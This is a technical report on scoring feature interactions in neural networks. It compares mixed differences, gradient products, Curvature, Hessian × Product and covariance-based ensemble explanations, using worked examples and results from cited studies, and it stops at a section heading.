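# Gradient, curvature and Hessian-times-input scores for feature interactions in neural networks

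## What a feature interaction is, and what a score for it should report

A feature interaction is the part of two input features' joint effect on a model's output that is left over after adding their separate effects. The features can be table columns, pixels or words. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) gave two networks the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained language model rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. In the language model, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" is a negative word, while the convolutional network mostly picked up negative pairs such as "movie bad".

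Statisticians studied interactions long before anyone looked for them in deep networks. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) found an interaction between time and location in bird counts from the United States. A fatal eye disease was spreading slowly out of the Northeast, so the year-to-year change in abundance depended on location. Neither variable alone would have pointed to the disease.

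We can score such an effect with several formulas that take little compute. One can multiply the two inputs together, take a second derivative of the output, or multiply that second derivative by the inputs. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients when a network trains, can also compute the second derivative. To judge whether any of these scores is right, we first need to define what a score should measure.

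### Additive models and the mixed second derivative

Take a model f that turns an input x = (x_1, ..., x_p) into a single number, such as a price or the raw score for one class. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, say that two features interact if the change in output from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. If features i and j do not interact, the model splits into two parts:

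f(x) = (a function without x_i) + (a function without x_j)

Each part can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the other features. Sorokina and colleagues give the example sin(x1 + x2) + x1·x3, in which x1 interacts with both x2 and x3, but x2 and x3 do not interact because the sine term contains no x3 and the product contains no x2. They also warn against the common mistake of confusing interaction with correlation. Two features can be correlated in the data even if the model simply adds their effects, and a model can multiply two features that are statistically independent.

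For a smooth model, we can test for an interaction with calculus. The gradient lists the output's slope along each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, and its entry H_ij measures how fast the slope along x_i changes as x_j changes. If f splits as above, the slope along x_i comes entirely from the part that doesn't depend on x_j, so changing x_j doesn't affect that slope and H_ij is zero at every input.

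Friedman and Popescu extend this to a whole model by counting two features as interacting if the average of H_ij² over the data is above zero. Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling. This notion of interaction is *global* because it gives one answer per pair of features across all inputs. They measure the interaction's strength with the H statistic, whose name is unrelated to the Hessian. For each setting of the two features, they average the model's output over the other features' values in the data. The statistic gives the share of this average's variation that no sum of one-feature functions captures. Its value depends on the data as well as the model. For the product x1·x2 with independent features of variance 1, the squared statistic is 1 if both features have mean 0, and 1/3 if both have mean 1.

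A *local* score concerns one input. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) makes the global notion local by dropping the average and using H_ij around a given point. It also drops the square to keep the direction of the effect. The two notions can disagree and both be correct. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z), is not additive. But wherever x1 and x2 are both positive, it equals x1 + x2, so the two features do not interact for changes that stay inside that region.

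The derivative test requires a smooth function. The output of a ReLU network, built from max(0, z), is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, as Torop and colleagues point out. The average squared second derivative is therefore zero for any continuous data, and the test would classify every ReLU network as additive. The definition by splitting still works for these networks.

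### The reference input and the mixed difference

A derivative describes the effect of very small changes, but a person reading an explanation usually wants to know what a word contributes by being there at all. Measuring that requires an input that represents the feature's absence, here called the reference input and written r. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) describes it as conveying an "absence of signal". For a language model, r may be a word vector of zeros or a padding symbol, both of which *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) mentions.

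Most papers call this input a baseline, but they also use that word for a simple method against which they test a new one. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020), for example, has three "simple baselines" in the second sense. This report calls the stand-in a "reference input" and the simple method a "comparison rule". Many papers write x' for the reference input, but Eberle and colleagues use x' for a second, real input.

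With a reference input in hand, keep all the other features fixed and evaluate the model four times:

mixed difference = f(x_i, x_j) − f(x_i, r_j) − f(r_i, x_j) + f(r_i, r_j)

The interaction between two features is the output with both present, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither. Two small models serve as examples, both with a reference input of zero. One is the product x1·x2. The other is the capped sum min(1, x1 + x2), which rises with either feature until it reaches 1 and which a single ReLU unit computes as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

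| | Product at (2, 3) | Capped sum at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both features present | 6 | 1 |
| Only x1 present | 0 | 1 |
| Only x2 present | 0 | 1 |
| Neither present | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed difference | 6 | −1 |

In the product, neither feature changes the output alone, so the whole output of 6 is interaction. In the capped sum, either feature alone is enough to reach the ceiling. The separate effects add up to 2, but the model returns 1, so the interaction is −1. In general, for a model of two features, the change from the reference output f(r) to the output f(x) equals the effect of the first feature alone, plus the effect of the second alone, plus the mixed difference.

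Tsang and colleagues picture the four evaluations as the corners of a rectangle. If a plane passes through all four output values, the mixed difference is zero; otherwise, its size measures how far the values are from lying on one. Their detector, part of a method called Archipelago, divides the mixed difference by the rectangle's two side lengths and squares the result. The quotient, before squaring, estimates the second derivative, which is why *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) describes the procedure as a secant approximation of the Hessian.

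### The rectangle identity

Even for large steps, the mixed difference exactly equals the mixed second derivative integrated over the whole rectangle, rather than evaluated at one point. This follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus twice.

Let D(t) be the effect of switching feature i from r_i to x_i while feature j has the value t:

D(t) = f(x_i, t) − f(r_i, t)

The mixed difference is D(x_j) − D(r_j), the effect of feature i when j is present minus its effect when j is absent. A difference between two values of a function is the integral of its slope, so the mixed difference equals the integral of D'(t) from r_j to x_j. Now D'(t) is itself a difference, between the slope along j at x_i and the slope along j at r_i. That in turn is the integral of H_ij from r_i to x_i. Put together:

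mixed difference = ∫ ∫ H_ij(s, t) ds dt, with s running from r_i to x_i and t from r_j to x_j

For the product, H_12 is 1 everywhere, and the rectangle from (0, 0) to (2, 3) has area 6, so the integral is 6.

The capped sum has slope 1 along x1 where x1 + x2 is below 1, and slope 0 where it is above 1. Its Hessian is therefore zero on both sides of the line x1 + x2 = 1 and undefined on the line itself, so all of the interaction comes from the kink at the line. For any x1 between 0 and 1, raising x2 from 0 to 1 takes the input across the line, and the slope along x1 drops from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Integrating that change over x1 from 0 to 1 gives −1, which equals the mixed difference.

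*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that ReLU networks have a Hessian in the sense of a distribution, which is meaningful under an integral even where it has no value at a point. The paper uses this Hessian to bound how far an explanation can change between nearby inputs, and, as in the rectangle identity, it appears only inside an integral. The rectangle identity therefore holds for ReLU networks as well as smooth models, but formulas that evaluate H_ij at a single input don't carry over to ReLU networks.

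The identity also completes the derivative test for smooth models. If H_ij is zero everywhere, then every mixed difference is zero, and rearranging the four terms gives

f(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i, r_j) + f(r_i, x_j) − f(r_i, r_j)

No term in the sum on the right-hand side contains both x_i and x_j. So the mixed derivative is zero everywhere if and only if the function can be written as a sum of two such terms.

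The mixed difference gives the net interaction between two particular inputs, so a value of zero does not prove that two features never interact. H_ij can be positive in one part of the rectangle and negative in another, and these contributions can cancel. For example, sin(πx1)·sin(πx2) is zero at all four corners of the unit square, so its mixed difference there is zero, though the function is about as far from additive as the plain product x1·x2.

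Each second-derivative rule is a substitute for the integral that takes less computation. Computing H_ij only at the input is like trying to estimate the volume under a surface above a rectangle from the surface's height at one corner.

### What to ask of a score

Jumelet and Zuidema distinguish *faithful* explanations, which report what the model computes, from merely plausible ones, which look right to a person. The distinction matters for interactions because a model can contain interactions that do not exist in the world. Friedman and Popescu explain that when features are strongly correlated in the training data, even a highly accurate model may represent a curved effect of one feature as an interaction with another. A faithful score has to show this interaction because it is in the model, even though it is spurious as a claim about the world.

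At a minimum, an interaction score should be zero when the model is additive in the two features. A scoring rule that fails this requirement indicates interactions that do not exist, and correct scores on other models do not make up for that.

The score should also have a sign, because features that amplify each other and features that make each other redundant interact in opposite ways. Janizek and colleagues give the example of exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. Each feature alone raises the output by 1, but together they bring it back to 0, so the mixed difference is −2 with a zero reference input. Squaring this gives 4, the same score as for a mixed difference of +2. Losing the sign may be acceptable for detecting whether features interact, as in Archipelago's detector, but it is hard to defend for explaining a prediction.

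A score should also report the size of an interaction. The mixed difference is in the units of the output, so a value of 6 for the product means that 6 of the output is due to the combination. Janizek and colleagues want something similar from their score, Integrated Hessians, which averages second derivatives along a path from the reference input. Their scores, counting each feature's own share, add up to f(x) − f(r), and they argue that without such a property it is unclear how to interpret the scale of an interaction. Eberle and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks without bias terms, the scores from their method sum to the model's output.

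Finally, the score has to depend on the model. A formula that uses only the inputs gives the same answer for a trained network, an untrained one and a network trained on a different task. Janizek and colleagues checked whether their method's scores changed when they scrambled the network and the data, and the method passed.

The mixed difference meets all four demands, but Tsang and colleagues object to using it as an explanation. Suppose a review contains the words "bad" and "awful", and either word is enough to make the verdict fully negative. This is the capped sum with its sign flipped. The output is 0 at the reference, −1 with either word alone and −1 with both, so the mixed difference is +1. A reader who sees a positive score for "bad" and "awful" will probably think something is broken. Tsang and colleagues would instead assign the pair its total effect, which is the output with both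 words present and everything else at the reference, minus the output at the reference. Here the total effect is −1.

They have a point about how people read such scores. But the total effect does not isolate the interaction. For the additive model x1 + x2 at (1, 1) it is 2, although the features do not interact, so it does not meet the most basic requirement above. Tsang and colleagues themselves use the squared mixed difference to decide which features interact, and use the total effect only afterwards. The mixed difference remains the better standard for scoring the interaction itself, as long as readers take +1 to mean "less negative than the two words separately would suggest".

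### A standard that rests on a choice

The mixed difference is exact only relative to a chosen reference input. For the product x1·x2 it equals (x1 − r1)(x2 − r2). At the input (2, 3), a reference of (0, 0) gives 6, (1, 1) gives 2, and (3, 1) gives −2, so even the sign can change while the model and input stay the same. This happens because a function can be split into an interaction term and separate effects in more than one way. For example, x1·x2 can be rewritten as (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) + x1 + x2 − 1. The interaction term at (2, 3) is then 2, and the rest is in the separate effects.

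For scores of single features, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual reference inputs: all zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data, or a purpose-built input such as a blurred image. They conclude that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that papers should state those assumptions. The same applies at least as strongly to scores for pairs. Zeros are convenient, but Jumelet and Zuidema note that a fixed stand-in may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, on which the network can behave erratically. Averaging over many reference inputs reduces this problem but requires choosing a distribution to draw them from.

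The mixed difference for two features can also depend on the values of the remaining features. An example is the three-feature capped sum, min(1, x1 + x2 + x3), with input (1, 1, 1) and a zero reference. If x3 stays at 0, the mixed difference for x1 and x2 is −1, as before. If x3 stays at 1, the output is 1 whether x1 and x2 are 0 or 1, so the mixed difference is 0.

Tsang and colleagues call the values of the other features the context. Averaging over every context in which each other feature is either present or absent would be thorough, but with 40 features, a single pair has 2^38 contexts, about 275 billion. They instead average the squared scores from two contexts, one with all other features present and one with all of them absent, because they argue that interactions requiring a particular mixture are unlikely. For the three-feature capped sum, this gives 0.5, halfway between a full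 interaction and none, which is a reasonable compromise even though neither context produces that value on its own.

Once the reference input and the context are fixed, the mixed difference has one correct value, so we can measure how closely a formula that needs less compute approximates it. A second derivative on its own needs no reference input, but it still depends on the context. To estimate the effect of a whole feature from it, we must also choose how far the feature has moved. Multiplying by the input values assumes that the feature has moved from zero.

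### Where the three named rules come from

The names Saliency, Curvature and Hessian × Product, as a set of comparison rules for pairs of features, come from Eberle and colleagues. They wanted to explain why a network rates two inputs as similar. Their models convert each of the inputs x and x' into a list of numbers and output the dot product of the two lists, so an explanation has to score pairs made of one feature from x and one from x'. There was no well-established method for this. They therefore set up three simple formulas against which to test their own method, BiLRP, on a digit-matching task with a known answer:

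- Saliency: (x_i x'_j)²
- Curvature: (H_ij)²
- Hessian × Product: x_i x'_j H_ij

Jumelet and Zuidema trace the squared second derivative to older statistical definitions by Friedman and Popescu and by Sorokina and colleagues. They also use the multiplied version, which they call Hessian × Input, on models with a single input.

All three formulas can be described using the rectangle. With a zero reference input, x_i x'_j is the rectangle's signed area, and H_ij is the height of the second derivative at the corner where the actual input lies. Saliency is the area squared and does not depend on the model. Curvature is the height squared, regardless of the rectangle's size. Hessian × Product is the area times the height, which equals the integral whenever the height is constant over the rectangle.

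## Scores built from the inputs and first derivatives

### The Saliency rule

The Saliency rule of Eberle and colleagues, (x_i x'_j)², becomes (x_i x_j)² for a model with a single input. It contains neither a gradient nor the model's output. The name is misleading, because a saliency map is usually a map of gradients. For example, *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for the slope of a network's output along each letter of a DNA sequence.

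Suppose one network counts the matching digits in two sequences and a second returns minus that count. The Saliency rule gives each pair of digits the same score in both networks. At the input (2, 3), it gives 36 for x1·x2, −x1·x2 and x1 + x2, although their mixed differences with a zero reference are 6, −6 and 0.

The Saliency rule is useful as a baseline because it shows how well someone could do just by pairing up the large inputs, though it explains nothing about the model. If the features that interact also tend to have large values, a new method can look good for that reason alone, and we can detect this because the Saliency rule will score almost as well. If every feature is either 0 or 1, the rule gives the same score to every pair of features that are present, so it can't rank those pairs.

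### Gradient × Input and products of gradients

Gradient × Input scores a single feature by multiplying its value x_i by g_i, the slope of the output along that feature. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this score as a first-order Taylor approximation of the change in output when we set the input to zero. The approximation assumes that the slope stays constant between x_i and zero, so that removing the feature lowers the output by x_i g_i. It is exact for a linear model.

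Gradient × Input can be badly wrong when the slope changes between the input and zero. For example, the capped sum min(1, x1 + x2) has zero slope along x1 at the input (2, 0), so x1 gets a score of zero, even though setting x1 to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Not Just a Black Box* criticises gradient-based scores for this reason.

The simplest way to get a score for a pair is to multiply two of these quantities. One version is the product of the gradients, g_i g_j. Another is the product of the Gradient × Input scores, x_i g_i x_j g_j. Here is how they compare with the mixed difference, again with a zero reference:

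| | x1 + x2 at (2, 3) | x1·x2 at (2, 3) | −x1·x2 at (2, 3) | Capped sum at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed difference | 0 | 6 | −6 | −1 |
| Saliency rule | 36 | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| Product of gradients | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Product of Gradient × Input scores | 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

Both products are nonzero for the additive model x1 + x2, which has no interaction. For the capped sum at (1, 1), both slopes are zero, so both products are zero even though the inputs interact. The product of gradients matches the mixed difference for x1·x2, but only by accident. Doubling the model's output doubles the mixed difference to 12 but quadruples the product of gradients to 24.

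These products measure whether both features matter at this point. The product of gradients is nonzero when a small change in each feature alone would change the output. It is positive if increasing either feature moves the output in the same direction, and negative if the directions differ. The products don't measure whether the effect of one feature depends on the other.

A score computed only from the input, the output and the gradient at one point cannot distinguish interactions from additive effects. At any input, a smooth model has a tangent plane, which is a linear function with the same value and slopes there. Such a score must therefore be the same for the model and its tangent plane. The tangent plane is additive, so a score that is zero for every additive model must also be zero for every smooth model.

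### How far one-feature scores can go

Gradient × Input uses the slope at only one point. Integrated Gradients, a popular alternative, averages the slope along the straight line from the reference input to the actual input, then multiplies by how far the feature has moved. Janizek and colleagues show that it still can't reveal the interaction in exclusive-or. With a zero reference, it gives the same scores when both features are on as when both are off, even though the features have separate effects that an interaction cancels in the first case and no effects in the second.

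A more general result comes from Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They consider any method for scoring single features that has three properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(r), the change in output from the reference input.
- Sensitivity: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores.

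At any point x_0, a smooth model is the sum of its tangent plane and a remainder. By linearity, each feature's score for the model is its score for the plane plus its score for the remainder. Completeness and sensitivity fix the score for the plane as the feature's slope at x_0 times x_i − r_i, where r is the reference input. So every method that satisfies linearity, completeness and sensitivity equals a version of Gradient × Input, measured from the reference input, plus the method's own score for the remainder.

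Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that, for inputs between 0 and 1, the length of the remainder's score is at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of features, M is the largest size of the Hessian anywhere in that range, and L limits how much the method's scores can change when the model changes slightly. If the model is linear, M is zero and every such method gives the same scores, but the methods can differ more when the model is strongly curved.

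Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the network and then shrinking the smoothing toward zero. But the second derivative at a smoothed kink grows as the kink gets sharper, so M grows without limit and the bound no longer constrains anything.

The same three properties also show why combining one-feature scores won't detect interactions. For x1·x2 at (2, 3) with a zero reference, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 3, half the output of 6. The additive model 1.5·x1 + x2 also gets 3 and 3 at that input. As long as every feature differs from its reference value, we can always build a linear model with the same scores by dividing each feature's score by x_i − r_i and using the results as weights. Any method with the three properties gives this linear model the original scores, so no formula applied to those scores alone can distinguish the two models.

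### Comparing scores at two inputs

We can use these scores to test for an interaction between features i and j by computing the score for i twice, once with j present and once with j removed. If the model is additive in the two features, the score for i shouldn't change.

With Gradient × Input and a zero reference, the change in the score is

x_i · [g_i(x_i, x_j) − g_i(x_i, 0)] = x_i · ∫ H_ij(x_i, t) dt, with t running from 0 to x_j

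Dividing the difference in slopes by x_j gives the average of the mixed derivative H_ij along one edge of the rectangle. The rectangle identity integrates H_ij over both features, whereas this score integrates it only over feature j, on the assumption that the result is the same at every value of feature i. This assumption holds exactly if the model is linear in x_i. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), removing x2 reduces the slope along x1 from 3 to 0, and multiplying the difference by x1 = 2 gives a score of 6.

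The step also works across the kinks of a ReLU network. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) notes that typical ReLU networks do not permit mixed partial derivatives, but their slopes differ from one linear piece to another. For the capped sum at (0.8, 0.8), the slope along x1 is 0 with x2 present and 1 without it, so the score is −0.8. The mixed difference is −0.6, so the score has the right sign but is somewhat too large in magnitude. At (2, 2), the slope along x1 is 0 with or without x2, because x1 alone is already past the ceiling. The score is therefore 0, although the mixed difference is −1. A nonzero change in slope proves that the model isn't additive in the two features, but the model can also be non-additive when the change is zero.

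The score can also depend on which feature we remove. For x1²·x2 at (2, 3), the mixed difference is 12. Removing x2 changes the Gradient × Input score of x1 by 24, while removing x1 changes the score of x2 by 12. The second change matches the mixed difference because the model is linear in x2.

These errors come from using a slope to score the first feature. If we instead score feature i by actually removing it and recording the change in output, then the difference between its scores with and without feature j is

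[f(x_i, x_j) − f(r_i, x_j)] − [f(x_i, r_j) − f(r_i, r_j)]

which is the mixed difference. The attraction of slopes is that one backward pass through the network supplies them for all features at once.

### Deep Feature Interaction Maps

Greenside and colleagues used this idea to build Deep Feature Interaction Maps, a method for DNA. Their networks predict, for example, whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. The input has four numbers for each position, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. The method scores every letter in the sequence, changes one letter, scores every letter again and takes the difference between the two sets of scores. It repeats this for each of the three possible replacements and keeps the largest change.

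The scores come from either Gradient × Input or DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced this version of DeepLIFT and explains that the comparison allows information to pass back through the network even where the gradient is zero. That could help with cases like the capped sum at (2, 2).

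The saving in computation is large. With one replacement per feature, 40 features need 41 backward passes, although there are 780 pairs.

To test the method, Greenside and colleagues generated 60,000 random sequences of 200 letters. They planted a short pattern called ELF1 in a third of them, another called SIX5 in another third, and both in the rest. They also scattered two irrelevant patterns through the sequences. They trained a network to identify the sequences with both ELF1 and SIX5, and it was 100% accurate on held-out data. Only the ELF1–SIX5 pair received high interaction scores, with either DeepLIFT or gradients.

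This result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. The other patterns didn't affect the answer, so a score that only measures whether both features matter would probably have identified the same pair. A harder test would include two patterns that each affect the output but don't interact.

Better evidence comes from a network that predicts how strongly a yeast protein called Cbf1 binds to DNA. Shimko, one of Greenside's co-authors, had already analysed this network with Le and others by fitting its predictions with a simpler model that had terms for single letters and pairs of letters. Deep Feature Interaction Maps recovered several of the strongest interactions they had found, including one between a T just before the central binding site and an A just after it. The two methods work differently, so their agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

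A more recent comparison was less favourable to Deep Feature Interaction Maps. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, planted 40, 60 or 80 kinds of interacting pairs in simulated DNA. The maps recovered the pairs less accurately than a method based on the network's attention weights when training included a penalty to keep those weights sparse. On the study's deeper network, the attention method was also over 100 times faster.

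The accuracy result calls for some caution because a network could classify many of the sequences correctly by counting patterns, without learning which ones belong together. Each positive sequence contained three planted pairs, or six patterns, while each negative sequence contained at most three. A faithful score for such a network would miss the planted pairs, and the test would count that as a mistake.

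The method is also limited to features with a few discrete values, as Janizek and colleagues point out, because it has to try every alternative value of the feature it changes. A DNA letter has only three alternatives, but a temperature or a pixel's brightness has many more, so someone has to choose a reference value.

### Variance across an ensemble

Multiplying first-order scores gives the right answer in one setting, when the goal is to explain disagreement within an ensemble. An ensemble is a group of networks that do the same task, and the variance of their predictions is a common measure of uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) seeks to identify the features, and pairs of features, that make the networks disagree.

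Let y_m be the output of network m and ȳ the average output. The variance s² is the average of (y_m − ȳ)² over the networks. Squaring makes the variance quadratic in the outputs, even if every network is linear.

Suppose that each network is linear with no constant term. Its output is then the sum of its Gradient × Input scores, which we can write as a_m1 + a_m2 + ... . The network's deviation from the average output is the sum of the deviations of its scores:

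y_m − ȳ = (a_m1 − ā_1) + (a_m2 − ā_2) + ...

Squaring this sum gives a term (a_mi − ā_i)(a_mj − ā_j) for every pair of features. Averaging that term over the networks gives the covariance of the two features' scores. The variance of the predictions is therefore the sum of all entries in the covariance matrix of the scores.

The networks 3·x1 + x2 and x1 + 3·x2 both return 4 at the input (1, 1), so the variance of their outputs is 0. Their scores are 3 and 1 for x1, and 1 and 3 for x2, so each feature's scores have a variance of 1. The covariance between the two features' scores is −1 and appears twice in the covariance matrix, so the matrix entries sum to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. Neither network contains an interaction, but the variance of their outputs does, because as a function of the inputs it is (x1 − x2)². Its mixed difference here is −2, which equals the sum of the two covariance entries.

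Bley and colleagues call this method CovGI when it uses Gradient × Input. For piecewise linear networks, they prove that each entry equals half the corresponding entry of the variance's Hessian, multiplied by the two feature values. The method needs only first derivatives because the networks' own second derivatives are zero inside each piece. The Hessian × Product rule of Eberle and colleagues is likewise a sum of products of Gradient × Input scores, because a dot product also multiplies outputs. If the networks have bias terms, their Gradient × Input scores may not add up to their outputs, and the entries may then not add up to the variance.

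The method also accepts other one-feature scores. CovLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs. *Not Just a Black Box* shows that LRP reduces to Gradient × Input when all activation functions are piecewise linear. Bley and colleagues use a modified version of LRP that they consider more robust.

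They tested these explanations on seven regression datasets, using ensembles of ten networks. For each of the 100 test examples with the highest variance, they ranked the features and replaced them one by one, starting with the most important. A good ranking should make the variance fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. They then repeated the test with dropout, running a single network ten times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. The average areas were:

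| Explanation | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, own variance only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, including pairs | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| CovGI, own variance only | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| CovGI, including pairs | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Gradient × Input applied to the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |

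Shapley values average the effect of adding a feature over different orderings of the features. In the ensemble test, they did better than CovLRP on one dataset, kin8nm, but CovLRP had the best average in both tests.

These results support using covariances, but they don't validate the scores for pairs. The test requires a ranking of single features, so Bley and colleagues either kept only each feature's own variance or added its covariances with all the other features. Using only the variances gave better averages every time. Bley and colleagues suggest that interaction terms are hard to assign to single features and become unreliable as the input moves away from the original example.

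The algebra also explains why CovGI with pairs scores almost the same as ordinary Gradient × Input. The Gradient × Input score of the variance is twice the covariance between a feature's score and the network's output. If the scores add up to the output, this is twice what CovGI with pairs gives, so both methods rank the features identically. Any difference comes from the bias terms. CovGI's advantage over ordinary Gradient × Input in this test therefore comes from leaving out the interactions.

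The pair scores were more useful in a study of German electricity prices. Bley and colleagues trained ten networks to predict the next day's prices and looked at three days in February 2020 when a storm produced a lot of wind power. Around midnight, CovLRP showed strong interactions between high renewable production and low demand. This suggested that uncertainty depends on the gap between the two, which is the demand left for other power stations to meet. Over the whole month, uncertainty tended to be higher when that gap was small, which makes the explanation plausible. A direct test of the pair scores would replace both features together and compare the change in variance with the changes from replacing each alone.

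## Curvature: the second derivative on its own

The Hessian entry H_ij measures how fast the slope along x_i changes with x_j at the input we want to explain. The gradient alone does not give this rate. For a tiny rectangle with one corner at that input, the mixed difference is approximately H_ij times the rectangle's area, so H_ij is the interaction per unit area at that input.

The Curvature rule of Eberle and colleagues squares this entry. Jumelet and Zuidema call the same formula Hessian, and *Feature Interaction Interpretability* uses it under the name Gradient-NID. Curvature is zero for every smooth additive model, so it passes the basic test that the Saliency rule and the products of gradients fail. For x1·x2, H_12 is 1 everywhere, so Curvature is 1 at both (2, 3) and (200, 300), although the mixed difference with a zero reference rises from 6 to 60,000.

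The sign of H_ij shows whether the slope along x_j rises or falls as x_i increases. Whether the influence of x_j gets stronger also depends on the sign of that slope. Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan (2024), in *Second Glance*, instead interpret H_12 together with the slope along x1, and conclude that x1 amplifies the influence of x2 if both are positive. But if the slope along x2 is −3 and H_12 is 1, raising x1 by 1 moves the slope along x2 to about −2, and x2 matters less than before.

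Squaring the second derivative removes its sign, so curvature is 4 both for x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, a smooth version of exclusive-or in which the features cancel each other, and for x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, in which they reinforce each other.

Squaring also exaggerates differences in size, since an interaction three times as strong gets nine times the score. The order of the pairs by strength stays the same, so squaring does no harm in a test that only checks which pair comes first. It helps when each feature consists of several numbers, as a word vector does, because positive and negative entries for a pair of words could cancel and hide a real interaction if they were added up without squaring.

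### Saturation

At the input (1, 1), the capped sum min(1, x1 + x2) is flat in every direction, so H_12 and Curvature are both 0, but the mixed difference is −1. The interaction arises where the sum reaches its cap, between the reference input and (1, 1), so a derivative at (1, 1) does not capture it.

The kink is not to blame. The function 1 − e^−(x1 + x2) is smooth and levels off gradually toward 1. Its mixed derivative is −e^−(x1 + x2), and its mixed difference with a zero reference is −(1 − e^−x1)(1 − e^−x2):

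| Input | Mixed difference | H_12 | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | −0.009 | −0.819 | 0.670 |
| (1, 1) | −0.400 | −0.135 | 0.018 |
| (3, 3) | −0.903 | −0.002 | 0.000006 |

The interaction gets stronger down the table, while Curvature falls almost to zero. Ranking the three inputs by Curvature would therefore put them in reverse order of interaction strength.

Jumelet and Zuidema warn that saturation can make the signal vanish in this way. The signal can vanish across a whole dataset, as in the exclusive-or network of Janizek and colleagues, which is flat at every data point.

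The opposite error is also possible. For sin(πx1)·sin(πx2) at (1, 1), the mixed difference from zero is 0, but H_12 is π², or about 9.9, and Curvature is about 97.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU network's Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so every pair of features gets a Curvature of zero at every input. If such a network were trained to reproduce x1·x2 almost perfectly for inputs between 0 and 10, its mixed difference at (2, 3) would be close to 6, but its Curvature would still be 0. Automatic differentiation returns these zeros without warning.

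Averaging the Hessian over many nearby points doesn't help because, as Torop and colleagues note, the average of zeros is zero. One has to smooth the network itself before computing the Hessian.

The digit-matching network of Eberle and colleagues does not have this problem because it ends in a dot product. Its mixed derivatives between the two inputs are sums of products of slopes, which can be nonzero.

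Some curvature also returns if we put a smooth function on top of the network. Take a classifier with two classes. The network outputs a raw score z, called the logit, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, z is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights w_i. The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), so the slope of the probability along x_i is p(1 − p)·w_i. Differentiating again along x_j gives

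mixed derivative of p = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) · w_i · w_j

This is generally not zero, but it comes entirely from the sigmoid. At a given input, the factor in front is the same for every pair, so Curvature ranks the pairs by the size of w_i·w_j, just as the product of gradients in the previous section does. Adding a sigmoid therefore changes the score from zero for every pair to a measure of whether both features matter, but the score still doesn't capture the interactions that the network learned through its kinks.

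The cross-entropy loss, which classifiers usually minimise in training, behaves similarly. If the model assigns probability p to the correct class, the loss is −log p and its mixed derivative is p(1 − p)·w_i·w_j. With many classes the formula has more terms, but Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) prove in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that it approaches a single product of this kind for confident predictions.

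Shahid and colleagues try to get around the zeros by training a second network to predict the first network's slopes from the same inputs. Differentiating the second network once then gives an estimate of the first one's second derivatives. They tested this on five features from each of two standard datasets, one about bank marketing and one about income. The second network predicted the slopes fairly well, with R² values of 0.914 and 0.826.

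Shahid and colleagues checked the resulting Hessians by comparing their signs with those of SHAP interaction values, which are based on Shapley values, for a separate model made of decision trees. The signs agreed in 45.4% of cases for the bank data and 50.4% for the income data, which is no better than guessing, since random signs match half the time on average. The researchers regard this as validation because they put the chance of random signs matching half the time at only about 0.01%, but that is roughly the chance that 12 or 13 particular signs all match. The comparison couldn't have settled the matter anyway, since the tree model may have learned different interactions. A good fit to the slopes also doesn't guarantee a good fit to how the slopes change.

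### Units and absent features

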